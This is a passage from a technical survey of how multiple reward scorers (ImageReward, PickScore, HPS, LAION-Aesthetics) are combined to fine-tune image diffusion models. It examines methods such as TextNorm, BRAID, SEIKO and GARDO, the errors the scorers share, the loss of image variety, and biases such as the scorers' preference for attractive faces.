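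Suppose a picture scores 1.0 with the real prompt, 0.9 with "three dogs" and 0 with "three cats". At τ = 0.5, its normalized score is 0.51. Another picture scores 0.8 with the real prompt, 0.2 with "three dogs" and 0 with "three cats", so its normalized score is 0.67. The second picture ranks higher because its scores for two dogs and three dogs are further apart.

Adding the same amount to an image's score for every prompt leaves the normalized score unchanged. TextNorm therefore cancels any bonus a scorer gives regardless of the prompt, even when every scorer in the ensemble gives the same bonus. This removes a bonus for golden light, but it also removes any credit for real beauty.

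TextNorm then combines the normalized scores of ImageReward and PickScore by taking either their average or that average minus a variance penalty. Kim and colleagues tested it on 550 prompts, with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images per prompt. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen matching image above a randomly chosen mismatched one.

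| Scoring method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, normalized over random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalized over contrasting prompts | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ImageReward and PickScore, normalized over contrasting prompts | **0.822** |

Adding the second scorer improved the result more than the contrasting prompts did, but this doesn't show that penalizing disagreement helps. Kim and colleagues used the plain average for the 300 of 550 prompts that combine two objects, such as a deer and a truck, and the variance penalty for the rest. They did not compare the two rules on the same prompts in their ablation. The penalty is also small unless λ is large, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, have a variance of only 0.04.

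The group then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts, with TextNorm, ImageReward or PickScore as the reward. One method generated 100 images per prompt and trained the model on the 10 best, weighted by their scores. When people compared how well the images matched the prompt, TextNorm won about twice as often as ImageReward or PickScore, with similar image quality. The other method, the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPO, gave TextNorm a larger lead on matching the prompt but reduced image quality.

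Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality fell because they had set TextNorm's parameters using judgments mainly about how well images matched the prompt. Another possible reason is that TextNorm's formula cancels any part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt, so the reward does little to protect image quality under strong optimization. All the TextNorm runs used the ensemble, so they don't show what the second scorer or the variance penalty contributed to training.

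### The lowest score from several retrained scorers

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, used a worst-case reward during training. Their method, BRAID, is mainly meant for problems such as DNA design, where researchers have a fixed set of laboratory measurements and can't easily make more. It trains a scorer r̂ on the existing data, estimates a limit g(x) on the scorer's error, and tunes a diffusion model to maximize the penalized reward r̂(x) − g(x). It adds a KL penalty to keep the output realistic, since g covers only errors in the score.

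BRAID comes with a guarantee. Let J(p) be the average true reward of generator p minus its KL penalty, and let Ĵ(p) be the same quantity with r̂ − g in place of the true reward. Assume that, for everything the original generator can produce, the scorer's error is at most g. The argument then has three steps:

1. The penalized reward never exceeds the true one, so the tuned generator p̂ satisfies J(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(p̂).
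2. Tuning maximizes Ĵ, so Ĵ(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) for any other generator π.
3. The penalized reward is at most 2g below the true one, so Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2E_π[g(x)], where E_π is the average over π's output.

Together these give

J(p̂) ≥ J(π) − 2E_π[g(x)].

The tuned generator is therefore nearly as good as any other generator whose output the scorer can judge reliably, but it may be much worse than one whose output falls where g is large.

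The method relies on g being a true upper limit on the scorer's error. Such limits are available if the scorer's architecture can represent the true reward exactly, which is doubtful for human taste. With neural networks, BRAID can use the bootstrap. It draws several new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, trains a scorer on each, and takes the lowest score as r̂ − g. If all the scorers overrate an image, even the lowest score is above the true reward, so g is too small. A second version of BRAID sets g according to how unfamiliar an image's features are, given the training data.

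In the image experiment, the group tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple prompts such as "cat" and "dog". They trained four bootstrapped scorers on about 255,000 images from a photography dataset, labeled by the LAION aesthetic model. That model also served as the true reward, except that an image scored zero if a vision-language model could not find the requested animal in it. Both versions of BRAID achieved a higher true reward than tuning to a single scorer with the same KL penalty.

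The run with the single, unpenalized scorer went badly wrong:

| Stage of training | Average true reward | Images without the requested animal |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The group used the true reward to select the best checkpoint for each method, so BRAID's advantage does not come only from avoiding this collapse. A developer with only the learned scores could not select checkpoints this way.

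The experiment tests for only a narrow kind of error. The scorers were learning to imitate the LAION model and, like it, used CLIP embeddings. Their errors came mostly from gaps in the data and from their smaller networks. The experiment treated any bias in the LAION model itself, such as its tendency to score oil paintings highly, as correct. The baseline also used one scorer rather than the average of four, so some of the bootstrap version's advantage may come from combining scorers rather than from taking the lowest score.

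### When disagreement is not a sign of error

Bootstrapped scorers are all trained to predict the same thing from samples of the same data. When they disagree about an image, it is probably because the data contained few images like it. Ready-made scorers can disagree because they measure different things. A plain but accurate picture may score high for matching the prompt and low for beauty, and both scores may be right.

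With ready-made scorers, the worst-case reward in effect requires an image to be acceptable in every respect. A developer may want that, but it is a decision about trade-offs rather than a way to detect errors. It may also reduce variety by ruling out images that excel in only one respect. The variance penalty is harder to justify because it can lower the reward for an image that matches the prompt better and is equally beautiful, as the example with image A shows.

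Ready-made scorers have an advantage too, because their different backbones and training data can reveal errors that retrained copies of one scorer would share. Developers therefore have to choose between retrained copies, whose disagreement is easier to interpret but misses shared biases, and ready-made scorers, whose disagreement reflects legitimate differences as well as errors.

Avoiding uncertain images also makes sense only when no new feedback is available. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SEIKO, which adds the uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. Its bootstrap version takes the highest score rather than the lowest. This steers the generator toward images that might be very good, and new feedback on those images then corrects the scorer before the next round.

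In the image test, the LAION aesthetic model supplied about 15,000 such judgments over four rounds. SEIKO's two versions scored 8.17 and 7.77, while a greedy version scored 6.24. The greedy version lacked the uncertainty bonus and the KL penalty that ties each round to the previous one, so the gap reflects both differences.

### Using disagreement to place the KL penalty

GARDO, developed by He and colleagues, trains the generator on a single, unmodified score. It uses two other scorers, LAION-Aesthetics and ImageReward, only to flag images whose training score looks suspiciously high, and it applies the KL penalty only to those images.

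Let w(r(x)) be the share of images in the batch that x outscores on the training score r, and let w(a(x)) and w(b(x)) be the same for the other two scorers. The suspicion score is

U(x) = w(r(x)) − [w(a(x)) + w(b(x))] / 2.

Suppose an image outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy, the training score, but only 20% on beauty and 30% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it is a strong candidate for the penalty. Another image outscores 30%, 90% and 80% of the batch on the same measures, so its U is −0.55. GARDO does not penalize it, although the scorers disagree about it almost as much. A variance penalty would treat the two images much the same, but only the first could be a successful exploit of the training score. Using ranks also avoids the problem of scorers having different scales.

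GARDO starts by flagging the 10% of images with the highest U. This share rises or falls when the average U leaves its recent range, but in practice it stayed around 10%. A good image flagged by mistake keeps its full reward, but the generator changes less in response to it.

GARDO makes two other changes. It replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 updates. To encourage diversity, it also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, measured with embeddings from the image encoder DINOv3. An unusual image therefore gets a boost only if it also scores above average.

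He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. The diversity figure is the mean pairwise cosine distance between DINOv3 embeddings, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Plain GRPO | **0.95** | 21.92 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
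| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | **22.5** | **10.17** | **5.15** | **0.97** | 21.73 |
| Gated KL with updated reference | **0.95** | 22.1 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO, with diversity term | **0.95** | 22.34 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 | **24.95** |

The gated KL penalty and the updated reference together kept the full gain on GenEval while recovering 70% of the diversity and 63% of the HPSv3 score that plain GRPO lost. Liang and colleagues found that runs with and without an ordinary KL penalty hack similarly at equal reward, so this result is better than their work would suggest. However, plain GRPO may have reached 0.95 earlier in the run and then kept getting worse.

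The table doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because that row also includes the updated reference. Testing the gate would require a run that keeps the reference updates but penalizes a random 10% of images. If that run performed as well, using the scorers' disagreement to choose which images to penalize would be adding nothing.

The quality results also offer only limited support for GARDO. Full GARDO beats the untuned model on Aesthetic and ImageReward, which He and colleagues list as unseen metrics, but the method uses these two scorers for flagging. On PickScore and HPSv3, which had no role in training, it scores slightly below the untuned model. The ordinary KL penalty gave better results than full GARDO on all four metrics but a much smaller gain on GenEval.

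The diversity term raised diversity above that of the untuned model, but it uses the same encoder as the evaluation, so the diversity score partly measures what training optimized. The effect also depends on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT in place of GRPO, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised HPSv3 to 12.17. Its diversity was 14.57, higher than the 11.78 of unregularized DiffusionNFT but far below the untuned model's 21.84.

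The pattern was similar when text accuracy was the reward. After 600 steps, plain GRPO had an accuracy of 0.93 and an HPSv3 score of 8.11, while GARDO had 0.92 and 9.75. By step 1,400, GARDO's accuracy had risen to 0.96 but its HPSv3 score had fallen to 9.51, so GARDO may only have delayed some of the damage.

A counting test supports the idea that penalizing every image holds back real improvements. He et al. trained models on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a KL penalty of 0.04 on every image, 28% for one trained with no penalty, and 38% for GARDO.

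The group also compared GARDO with training on a weighted sum of the same three scorers, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 each for Aesthetic and ImageReward. Text accuracy improved much more slowly with the sum, which is unsurprising because the generator was also being trained to raise the other two scores. The comparison shows that GARDO improves the main reward faster, but it doesn't show that GARDO resists hacking better than a sum does.

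### Errors that all the scorers share

None of these methods corrects an error that all the scorers share, because such an error leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. GARDO's U, for example, stays low when an exploit improves an image's rank equally on the training scorer and the other two.

Cautious rewards can even increase the relative reward for errors that scorers share. For example, two scorers might give an image the same score, and two changes might then raise its scores without improving it. One change adds 2 points to the first score and none to the second, while the other adds 1 point to both. Both changes raise the average by 1 point, but only the first is penalized for disagreement, and only the second raises the lowest score.

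| Reward | Gain from fooling one scorer | Gain from fooling both |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |

Two changes to an image can raise the average of two scores equally, one by inflating a single score and the other by inflating both. Penalizing disagreement or using the lowest score rewards the generator more for the change that inflates both. Low disagreement at the end of training is therefore not evidence of quality, since the generator may have learned to produce images that all the scorers overrate.

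Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which a language model's reply was long-winded and did not answer the user's question. Every reward model in the ensemble gave it a positive score, so taking the lowest score would still have rewarded it.

Artifacts pose the same problem for images, since Hong and colleagues found them to be a common failure across very different scorers. If an extra arm affects neither the training score nor the scores from GARDO's two flagging scorers, GARDO is unlikely to flag the image.

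Some methods address unreliable scores without comparing scorers. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) flattens a single scorer, so that small changes to the image or to the scorer's weights affect the score less. The generator then trains on the flattened scorer's gradients. This should help against high scores that depend on fragile details of an image. A broad preference for ornament or golden light would remain, because small changes to the image don't remove these features.

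## Does a combined reward keep the images varied?

Averages, lowest scores and variance-penalized scores each depend on a single image and its prompt. If a generator makes the same high-scoring picture from every seed, each copy gets the full reward. Combining scorers can change which picture the generator repeats, but it doesn't directly reward variety.

### One number per image

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that maximizing the expected reward without restraint puts all the probability on the top-scoring image, whatever the reward. The reason is easy to see with a finite list of possible images. The expected reward is

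E[r(x)] = Σ p(x) · r(x),

a weighted average of the scores, with the probabilities p(x) as weights. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number only when all the weight is on top-scoring images. Moving a little probability from image y to image x always changes the total in proportion to r(x) − r(y), no matter how common x already is. There are no diminishing returns to repetition.

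This explains why Clark and colleagues could not stop the collapse by randomly switching off parts of their scorer. Each image still has a fixed expected score, averaged over the random choices, and training maximizes that instead. The same reasoning applies to any combination of scorers that gives each image a single number, including the mean and the minimum. GRPO compares each image with others for the same prompt only by score, so near-identical images that score above the group's average all become more likely.

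The proof assumes that one image has the highest score. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. Learned scorers rarely produce exact ties, but rule-based ones often do. For example, a text-recognition program can give full marks to every legible sign. Adding a preference model breaks these ties, so it can remove variety that the rule-based scorer allowed.

The proof also describes only the end point, and real training stops earlier. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, model the path toward it. They divide a prompt's images into kinds, such as different compositions or lighting, and write wₖ for the share of kind k and r̄ₖ for its average reward. The shares then change according to

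dwₖ/dt = wₖ · (r̄ₖ − average reward over all kinds).

It follows that the logarithm of the ratio between two shares changes at a rate equal to the gap between their rewards. With an averaged reward, that gap is the mean of the individual scorers' gaps. If one scorer puts side views 0.3 points ahead of front views and another puts them 0.3 points behind, the pressure cancels. If both put side views 0.3 points ahead, front views disappear as fast as they would with one scorer. (The equation leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of scores, which speeds up the loss when the gaps are small.)

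A generator could lose one of two looks by chance even if both earn the same reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning gets its training signal only from images the current model produces. Once a kind of image stops appearing, neither the reward nor the KL penalty can act on it.

Like Clark and colleagues, Jena and colleagues call this loss of variety "reward hacking", and they conclude that it does not come from deficiencies in existing rewards. That is true of the loss of variety, which would happen even if the scorer judged individual images perfectly, but quality falls only if the scorer is flawed. A better ensemble can therefore protect quality without removing the cause of the lost variety.

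### What averaging does under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty the best generator is no longer a single picture but the reference model reweighted by score. For scorer k alone, it is

pₖ(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(rₖ(x)/β) / Zₖ,

where Zₖ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and β plays the part of temperature.

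Now replace the single score with the average of K scores. Since p_ref is the product of K copies of p_ref^(1/K), the new optimum is

p_avg(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp( Σₖ rₖ(x) / (Kβ) ) ∝ [p₁(x) · p₂(x) · … · p_K(x)]^(1/K).

This distribution is the normalized geometric mean of the distributions that tuning on each scorer separately would produce at the same β. If the average is weighted, the weights become the exponents.

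A geometric mean is low when any of its values is very low. Suppose one tuned model makes a certain picture 10% of the time and another makes it 0.1% of the time. The ordinary average of these probabilities is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 1% before normalization. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an identity showing that the normalized geometric mean has the lowest average KL(p ‖ pₖ) of any distribution p. That divergence is large when p often makes images that model k almost never makes. An averaged reward therefore favors images that all the scorers rate well. Whether this leaves more variety depends on how their preferences overlap.

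### Four looks, two scorers

Suppose the reference model makes four looks, A to D, equally often, and β is 0.25. One extra point of reward makes a look e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. The scorers are already on the same scale. In the first case, scorer 1 gives the four looks (2, 2, 0, 0) and scorer 2 gives them (2, 0, 2, 0). The last column shows the chance that two randomly chosen images have different looks, which is 75% before tuning.

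| Reward | A | B | C | D | Two images differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 50% |
| Scorer 2 | 50.0% | <0.1% | 50.0% | <0.1% | 50% |
| Average | 96.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% | <0.1% | 7% |
| Lowest score | 99.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.2% |
| Half the images from each separately tuned model | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | <0.1% | 63% |

Tuning on either scorer alone leaves two looks, but combining the scorers causes a collapse toward look A, the only one that gets a high score from both. Averaging the scores almost eliminates the other looks, and using the lowest score eliminates them even more completely.

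In the second case, scorer 1 gives (2, 0, 1, 0) and scorer 2 gives (0, 2, 1, 0).

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Two images differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 98.1% | <0.1% | 1.8% | <0.1% | 4% |
| Scorer 2 | <0.1% | 98.1% | 1.8% | <0.1% | 4% |
| Average | 33.1% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 0.6% | 67% |
| Lowest score | 1.7% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Half the images from each separately tuned model | 49.1% | 49.1% | 1.8% | <0.1% | 52% |

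This time the scorers' preferences for A and B cancel, so tuning on the average score spreads the images evenly over three looks. Tuning on the lowest score again produces only one look, but it is C, which neither scorer ranks first.

Both tables compare rewards at the same β, which exaggerates the differences, because the tuned models end up at different distances from the reference. In the first case, the KL divergence is 0.69 for a single scorer and 1.21 for the average. Raising β to 0.48 brings the averaged model back to 0.69. Look A then makes up 79% of its images, and two images differ 36% of the time rather than 7%. In the second case, the averaged model's divergence is only 0.26. Tuning with a single scorer to the same divergence, at a β of about 1.17, gives a 61% chance that two images differ, close to the average's 67%. Both effects keep their direction, but most of the apparent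 gain in the second case comes from the model staying closer to the reference.

Drawing half the images from each separately tuned model keeps more variety than a single scorer in both cases. It also keeps each scorer's mistakes. If scorer 2's high score for C in the first case is an error, the mixture still makes C a quarter of the time, compared with 1.8% for the averaged reward. The mixture has a reward of its own, too. Because Z is the same for both scorers in these examples, it is the optimum for

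β · log( average over k of exp(rₖ(x)/β) ),

which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as an optimistic reward, since it is never below the mean. At a low β it is close to the highest of the scores. An image needs only one enthusiastic scorer, whereas the worst-case reward requires all of them. In this respect resistance to exploitation and variety pull in opposite directions: demanding agreement filters out one scorer's errors along with the looks that only one scorer likes. (Merging the weights of the two models produces a single new network, not this mixture.)

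### Measured diversity

Tuning an image generator with a single scorer can make its images much less varied. Liu, Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* and measured diversity with DreamSim, an image-similarity model trained to match human judgments. Diversity fell from 0.647 to 0.376 with PickScore as the reward and to 0.387 with HPSv2. Adding a KL penalty raised those figures only to 0.401 and 0.403. Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to HPSv2.1 in *ImageReFL* and found that faces became more alike and spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

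The choice of scorer may also affect how varied the images are. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, whose baseline used no KL penalty, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a DreamSim diversity of 0.128 when tuned to PickScore and 0.163 when tuned to HPSv3. *ReNFT* (2026) reports 0.119 for a model tuned to PickScore and 0.149 for one tuned to GenEval, the object-checking benchmark, though on different test prompts. Figures from different papers are not comparable, because their prompts and procedures differ, and none of these comparisons matched the runs for distance from the reference model. Still, an ensemble could plausibly give more varied images than one of its members and less varied images than another, so a fair test must also tune a model to each member alone.

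The closest to a direct comparison is in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, which includes two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with DiffusionNFT. One version used GenEval as its only reward, while the other also used PickScore and related preference models. Each version generated 64 images per prompt for 256 prompts from GenEval and 256 from DrawBench, a more general test set.

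| Model | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Drift from untuned model, DrawBench | ImageReward, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.302 | 0.274 | – | 0.859 |
| GenEval only | 0.109 | 0.143 | 1,437 | 1.091 |
| GenEval and preference models | 0.102 | 0.106 | 1,702 | 1.457 |

Both versions lost most of their variety. On GenEval prompts, the gap between them is too small to mean much, since repeated runs of other methods in the same paper had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.021. On DrawBench, the version with more rewards produced clearly less varied images. The paper concludes that adding rewards does not by itself fix collapse, and the figures support that.

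These results don't show that the extra scorers caused the additional loss on DrawBench. The multi-reward model was a published checkpoint, while the group trained the GenEval-only model itself, with one seed. According to the training times reported for the two methods, the multi-reward model took about ten times as long to reach a similar GenEval score. It also moved farther from the untuned model (see the drift column). The group sampled from the multi-reward model at a guidance scale of 1.0 and from the other at 4.5. Guidance makes a picture follow its prompt more closely, and higher values usually reduce variety, so the lower setting would normally have favored the multi-reward model. But developers can also tune a model to work without guidance, which may build the same loss of variety into its weights.

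No published experiment appears to compare one scorer with several both at equal numbers of updates and at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Such an experiment would tune the same generator separately to each scorer, to their average and to their lowest score, using the same prompts, number of updates and sampling settings. It would need several random seeds and regular checkpoints, with KL divergence estimated at each checkpoint. The experimenters could then compare per-prompt diversity at equal numbers of updates and again at equal divergence. The experiment would also need a held-out measure of quality, since broken images can look diverse.

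Using the same β for every run would not be enough. The average of two standardized scores varies less than either score unless they agree perfectly, so the averaged reward tunes the generator less strongly. That alone may make its images look more varied. The effect of a given β also differs between generators. In the tests by Jena and colleagues with PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best images at a penalty weight of 0.1, while SDXL did well at 10, where the smaller model broke down.

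The experiment should include a pair of scorers that share one favorite look but differ on the others, and a pair with opposite favorites. Based on the four-look example, averaging should reduce variety for the first pair and increase it for the second, even at equal divergence. A comparison with a sample drawn half from each separately tuned model would show how much variety is lost by combining the rewards.

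### Rewards that depend on the whole set

Several scorers can encourage variety directly if training combines their scores over a set of images instead of within each image. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three options, which two scorers rate (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the reward is the lower score of each option, the third option is best, with a reward of 1. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scorers' averages over everything produced, the best strategy is to choose the first and second options equally often, which makes both averages 1.5.

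*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to images. The method takes each scorer's highest score in a set of images and adds these maxima. An image gets credit on a scorer only if it raises that scorer's maximum. In the second four-look case, a set containing A and B scores 2 + 2 = 4, while two copies of A score only 2. In the first case, a single image of A already scores 4, and adding B or C doesn't raise the total. The method therefore protects variety only where the scorers give their highest scores to different images.

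Onoda and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven color scores, such as red, warm and dark, computed directly from the pixels. The seven scores of an image add up to one, so no image can score highly on all of them. In training, they also multiplied each score by PickScore to discourage poor images. They then generated 12 images for each new prompt, took the best score for each color and averaged the results. The average was 0.236 for the untuned model, 0.227 for GRPO with each image scored separately, and 0.370 for the set-based reward. This measure is close to the training objective, and ordinary preference models are not mutually exclusive in the way these colors are. But both tuned models used the same seven scores, and only the one that combined them over the set covered more colors.

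Another option is to reward each image for differing from the others generated for the same prompt. *Distribution-Based Regularization* tests this with GenEval as the only scorer, and compares models at the first checkpoint to reach a given GenEval score. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the only KL setting that reached the target on all three seeds had a diversity of 0.174. Adding a DreamSim term raised diversity by 29%, to 0.225, measured with a part of DreamSim that training had not used. This is still well below the untuned model's 0.302.

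Some methods leave the reward unchanged and limit the effect of tuning on the early denoising steps, which determine much of a picture's composition. *DiverseGRPO* reports that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Sorokin and colleagues use the untuned model for the first 10 of 40 steps and the tuned model for the rest, while Jena and colleagues shift gradually from one to the other. Both groups found a better balance between score and variety than with the tuned model alone. Their generators were tuned to one scorer at a time, but the technique would work equally well with a combined reward.

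## Do scorers trained on similar preferences favor the same look?

In the four-look example, averaging two scores kept the images varied only when the scorers gave their highest scores to different looks. Real image scorers give high scores to some of the same traits, most clearly attractive faces and a polished finish, but they differ on others, such as brightness and color.

### Where a shared taste could come from

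Preference scorers learn only from the pictures that annotators compared, so if every picture was glossy, the votes can't show whether annotators would have preferred a matte one. ImageReward and HPSv2 both draw on DiffusionDB prompts, and many of the pictures that ImageReward's annotators ranked came from Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that LAION-Aesthetics had selected. LAION-Aesthetics may therefore have influenced the annotators' choices indirectly, by narrowing the range of pictures they saw.

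The annotators' instructions overlapped too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares their wording. PickScore's web app told users to click the image they personally preferred. Annotators for the HPS models ranked images by personal aesthetic appeal, image quality and match to the prompt. ImageReward's instructions mentioned match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, but not beauty. This suggests that the looks PickScore and the HPS models favor should be more similar to each other than to those ImageReward favors, and this is true for faces.

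HPSv3 adds a filter that discards disagreement. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against tuning generators to one universal taste, point out that HPSv3's annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists before they could take part. Training then used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. Almost 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40.

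Such a filter removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which people have different tastes. The scorer must still score the traits people disagree about, so it extrapolates from the pairs that remain. Suppose people split evenly on saturated color, and newer generators draw both better hands and stronger colors than older ones. In most pairs that pass the filter, the image with better hands will win and will also have stronger colors, so the scorer may learn to reward both.

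An existing scorer predicts some of the datasets better than others. *Social Reward* (2024) reports that LAION-Aesthetics picks the human favorite in 72.6% of pairs from HPSv2's data, but in only about 57% of pairs from PickScore's and ImageReward's. HPSv2's pairs may be easier to judge, but plain CLIP does only slightly better on them than on PickScore's (62.5% against 60.8%), so an overlap in taste between LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2's data probably contributes to the gap. On choices from Picsart, an online creative community, LAION-Aesthetics reached 55.3% and CLIP 51.9%, both close to guessing. Preferences evidently depend on who is choosing and what they want the picture for.

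### Whose taste LAION-Aesthetics encodes

Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, built the aesthetic scorer on his own. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed how he did it from code, data and an unlisted video. About 60% of the training images and their ratings came from an English-language photography contest site, where members had voted on them. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 enthusiasts had rated, and 18 volunteers rated the remaining 6%. The typical image in the two smaller datasets had a single rating. Schuhmann chose the model's architecture by looking at its results, and he treated the three datasets equally because that suited his "subjective taste".

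The scorer also treats all the contest votes as points on one absolute scale, although members rated each photograph against others on the same theme, such as skyscapes, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, but the scorer was trained only on the average vote, so a daring picture with many admirers and many detractors counts the same as a mediocre one.

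When Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. The medium explains part of this, because the scorer gives low ratings to photographs of three-dimensional objects. But scores also differ among paintings, with a median of 7.09 for the Paris street scenes of Edouard Cortès, 5.51 for Picasso and 5.17 for Dalí.

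### How closely the scores agree

Some published results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between two scorers, A and B. Suppose their scores are jointly normal over the images for one prompt, with correlation c. Picking the image with the highest B score out of n raises the B score by an average of G. Picking by A instead raises the B score by an average of c · G, so dividing the second gain by the first gives c.

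In an appendix comparing scorers, Xu and colleagues used each of three to pick the best of 64 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and recorded the ImageReward scores of those picked. They also tuned the generator to each scorer with ReFL. The gains in the table are relative to the untuned generator, and the win rates are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the result to the untuned generator's.

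| Scorer used | ImageReward gain, best of 64 | Human win rate | ImageReward gain, tuning | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.23 | 73.3% | 0.50 | 58.4% |
| PickScore | 0.60 | 72.2% | 0.36 | 56.9% |
| HPS | 0.52 | 67.2% | 0.37 | 52.9% |

The best-of-64 gains imply that ImageReward's correlation is about 0.49 with PickScore and 0.42 with HPS. A second set of prompts gives 0.47 and 0.40.

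These are correlations between scores, which include true quality, and not between errors. If quality has variance V among the images, each error has variance s² and the errors have correlation ρ, then the correlation between the scores is

c = (V + ρs²) / (V + s²).

If image quality varies as much as each scorer's error, two scorers' ratings will have a correlation of 0.5 even when their errors are independent. The estimates for ordinary images are therefore compatible with little or no shared error. If the scorers are less accurate than that, the same correlations imply some shared error.

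The scores moved together more closely under tuning than under selection. Tuning to PickScore or HPS produced 71% and 74% of the ImageReward gain from tuning to ImageReward itself, compared with 49% and 42% for selection. On the second set of prompts, the figures were 103% and 94%. These ratios are not correlations, since one run may have changed the generator more than another. But images picked with HPS gained 0.52 on ImageReward and won 67% of human comparisons, while images from the generator tuned to HPS gained 0.37 and won only 53%. A gain on a second scorer may thus be weaker evidence of quality after tuning than after selection.

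Agreement between scorers matters more on tuned images than on ordinary ones because tuning amplifies only the changes that raise the reward. With an averaged reward, those are changes that the scorers jointly favor. Two scorers could score composition, color and subject differently, and so have a low correlation on ordinary pictures, but if both favor smooth skin, tuning would still make skin smoother.

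The correlation between scores on the tuned model's own images would not reveal a look that the scorers all favor, because a trait every image shares no longer makes the scores vary, as with the overlong summaries. It is more informative to check whether the scorers' average scores rise together from the reference model to the tuned one while people see no matching improvement.

Choosing images by one scorer does not always raise their scores from others. *TTS-VAR* (2025) describes a method that uses a scorer to decide which partly generated images to continue. With two candidates, choosing by ImageReward raised the average HPS score from 0.3069 to 0.3106 but left the LAION-Aesthetics score almost unchanged. Choosing by LAION-Aesthetics lowered the ImageReward score from 1.25 to 1.12. The inpainting experiments also showed that PickScore and HPSv2 push brightness and color in opposite directions.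 An ensemble can therefore combine scorers with different preferences and still favor one kind of face.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett traced a preference for attractive faces from people's votes to the scorers and then to generated images. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces each. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only those two avoids differences caused by AI artifacts. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

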